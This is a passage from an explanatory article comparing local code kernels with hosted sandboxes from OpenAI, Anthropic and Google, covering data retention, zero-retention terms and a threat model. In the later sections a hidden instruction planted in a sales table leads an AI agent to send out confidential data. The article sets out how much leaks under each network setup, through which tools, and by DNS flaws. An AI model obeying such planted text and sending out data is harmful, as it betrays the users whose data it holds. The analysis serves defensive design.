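| Anthropic, code execution tool | Up to 30 days as standard | In the container for up to 30 days; in the file store until deletion or a set expiry date | Not eligible |
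| Google Cloud, Agent Platform sandbox | Possible abuse logs; caches for up to 24 hours | In the sandbox for up to 14 days; the customer can change the limit | Google tells customers not to use the sandbox |

An OpenAI container and the 80 MB in it disappear after 20 idle minutes, but the 2 KB of printed rows can last longer. If the application first put `sales.csv` in OpenAI's file store, that copy also remains. Uploading the table directly to the container should avoid the lasting copy. OpenAI's newer Agents API keeps a session's data until the customer deletes it and isn't eligible for zero data retention.

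The local kernel has a clearer advantage under Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's hosted code execution tool isn't eligible for zero data retention, but a shell tool that runs on the customer's own machine is. If a customer with a zero data retention agreement used Claude Opus 5.5 with a local kernel, Anthropic wouldn't normally store the five rows. With the hosted tool, it could keep the whole table for 30 days. According to a separate Anthropic help page, files in the company's file store also remain until the customer deletes them, whatever the agreement says.

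The choice of model can cancel this advantage. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, unless it has agreed otherwise. A newer arrangement lets eligible organisations keep the safety records in their own storage. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a way to offer its most advanced models without keeping customers' data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems would look for misuse across related requests and send OpenAI only a limited warning, while the content stayed in storage the customer controls.

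A customer with a zero-retention agreement can also accidentally send data that the agreement doesn't cover. Anthropic's current web search tool filters results with hosted code execution unless the developer turns that off, and Anthropic doesn't block the request. Any data the filter handles then falls outside the zero-retention terms, even if the application runs all its own code locally.

Both companies make exceptions to zero data retention. Anthropic may keep a conversation for up to two years if its safety systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

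Google's developer service keeps prompts, their context and the model's output for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a second set of records, kept for the developer's own use. These are on by default for projects created since 26 October 2026 and last up to 55 days, though the developer can shorten the period or turn them off. An analyst who prints five rows from a local kernel could therefore leave two copies of them with Google for nearly two months.

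For health data, a contract can determine which arrangement an organisation may use. Anthropic offers US organisations an agreement for handling patient information under HIPAA, the country's health privacy law. The agreement can cover a shell tool on the organisation's own machine but doesn't cover hosted code execution, and Anthropic's service rejects requests for hosted execution from organisations set up under the agreement. A hospital with this agreement could let Claude read rows printed from the hospital's own computer but couldn't upload the table to Anthropic's sandbox.

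### If the model follows the hidden instruction

The model has to read the instruction before it can follow it. If it prints five of the 200,000 rows at random, the chance of including the one containing the instruction is 1 in 40,000. If the table lists the newest orders first, an attacker who has just placed an order may well appear in the first five rows. A request to look for unusual comments would also improve the attacker's odds. The odds don't depend on where the code runs, provided the model prints the same rows.

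According to *The Framing Gap*, a leak requires an agent that has access to confidential data, reads text from an untrusted source, and can act on the outside world. The sales table contains both confidential data and untrusted text, so the outcome depends on what else the code can reach and whether it can send anything out.

| Where the code runs | What it can read | Direct way out | Possible loss to the attacker |
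|---|---|---|---|
| Local kernel | The table, the user's other files, keys and open database connections | Yes | 80 MB plus whatever else the user can access |
| Hosted sandbox without network | The uploaded table and anything else placed there | No | Nothing by a direct connection |
| Hosted sandbox with network | The same | Yes, or only to approved addresses | 80 MB plus anything else placed there |
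| Local container with egress closed | The table and any other mounted files | No | Nothing by a direct connection |

The local kernel has the worst outcome. It sent the provider only 2 KB, but the attacker can now take the entire table. One database password could also expose millions of records that were never on the laptop.

Code running in a hosted sandbox with network access can send out the same 80 MB. The sandbox normally contains none of the analyst's other files, but a password is also at risk if the developer stores it in an environment variable there. Limiting network access to an allowlist of addresses helps if the attacker can't receive data through any of them.

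Turning the network off stops the code from contacting the attacker directly, except through flaws such as the DNS leaks found in ChatGPT and Amazon's sandbox. The model may still be able to send data out if the harness gives it other tools, such as one for sending email. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) studies this risk with a simulated banking assistant, using planted text to extract personal data the agent has seen while working.

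How much data can leak this way depends on how the tools work. If the model has to copy rows into an email itself, it can send only what it has read. A one-million-token context window holds about 4 MB at four bytes per token, or 10,000 rows, and the model would have to write out each row again. Anthropic's programmatic tool calling could allow a much larger leak, because the code could pass rows the model has never read to an email tool. An analyst who turns off the network should therefore also remove tools that can send data.

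The local container with egress closed exposes the least data in this example. The model's provider receives 2 KB, the code has no direct route to the attacker, and nobody else holds a copy of the table. This assumes that the harness runs outside the container. If the whole agent runs inside, it needs a connection to its model, so egress can't be closed unless the model is inside too. The sales table must also be the only file mounted in the container, because the code could print a password from any other mounted file, and printed output goes to the model's provider.

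An ordinary local kernel thus discloses less data than a hosted sandbox in normal use, but an attack on it can expose more. It loses its advantage in normal use when the model has to read most of the table, or when the analyst would upload only a small extract to a sandbox but lets a local agent read old outputs and other files. The advantage also matters less if the provider already stores the table. A company that keeps its sales data in Google Cloud, for example, doesn't reveal it to a new company by analysing it in Google's sandbox.

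If a local kernel runs under a separate login that can read only `sales.csv`, an attacker can take at most that table, the same as from a hosted sandbox with network access. A hosted sandbox can expose more than this kernel if someone has connected it to an email account or given it a key with broad permissions. It can also expose more if an attacker breaks into the provider's systems instead of tricking the model, because the attacker could take all 80 MB of the hosted copy, but only the printed rows if the analyst used a local kernel.
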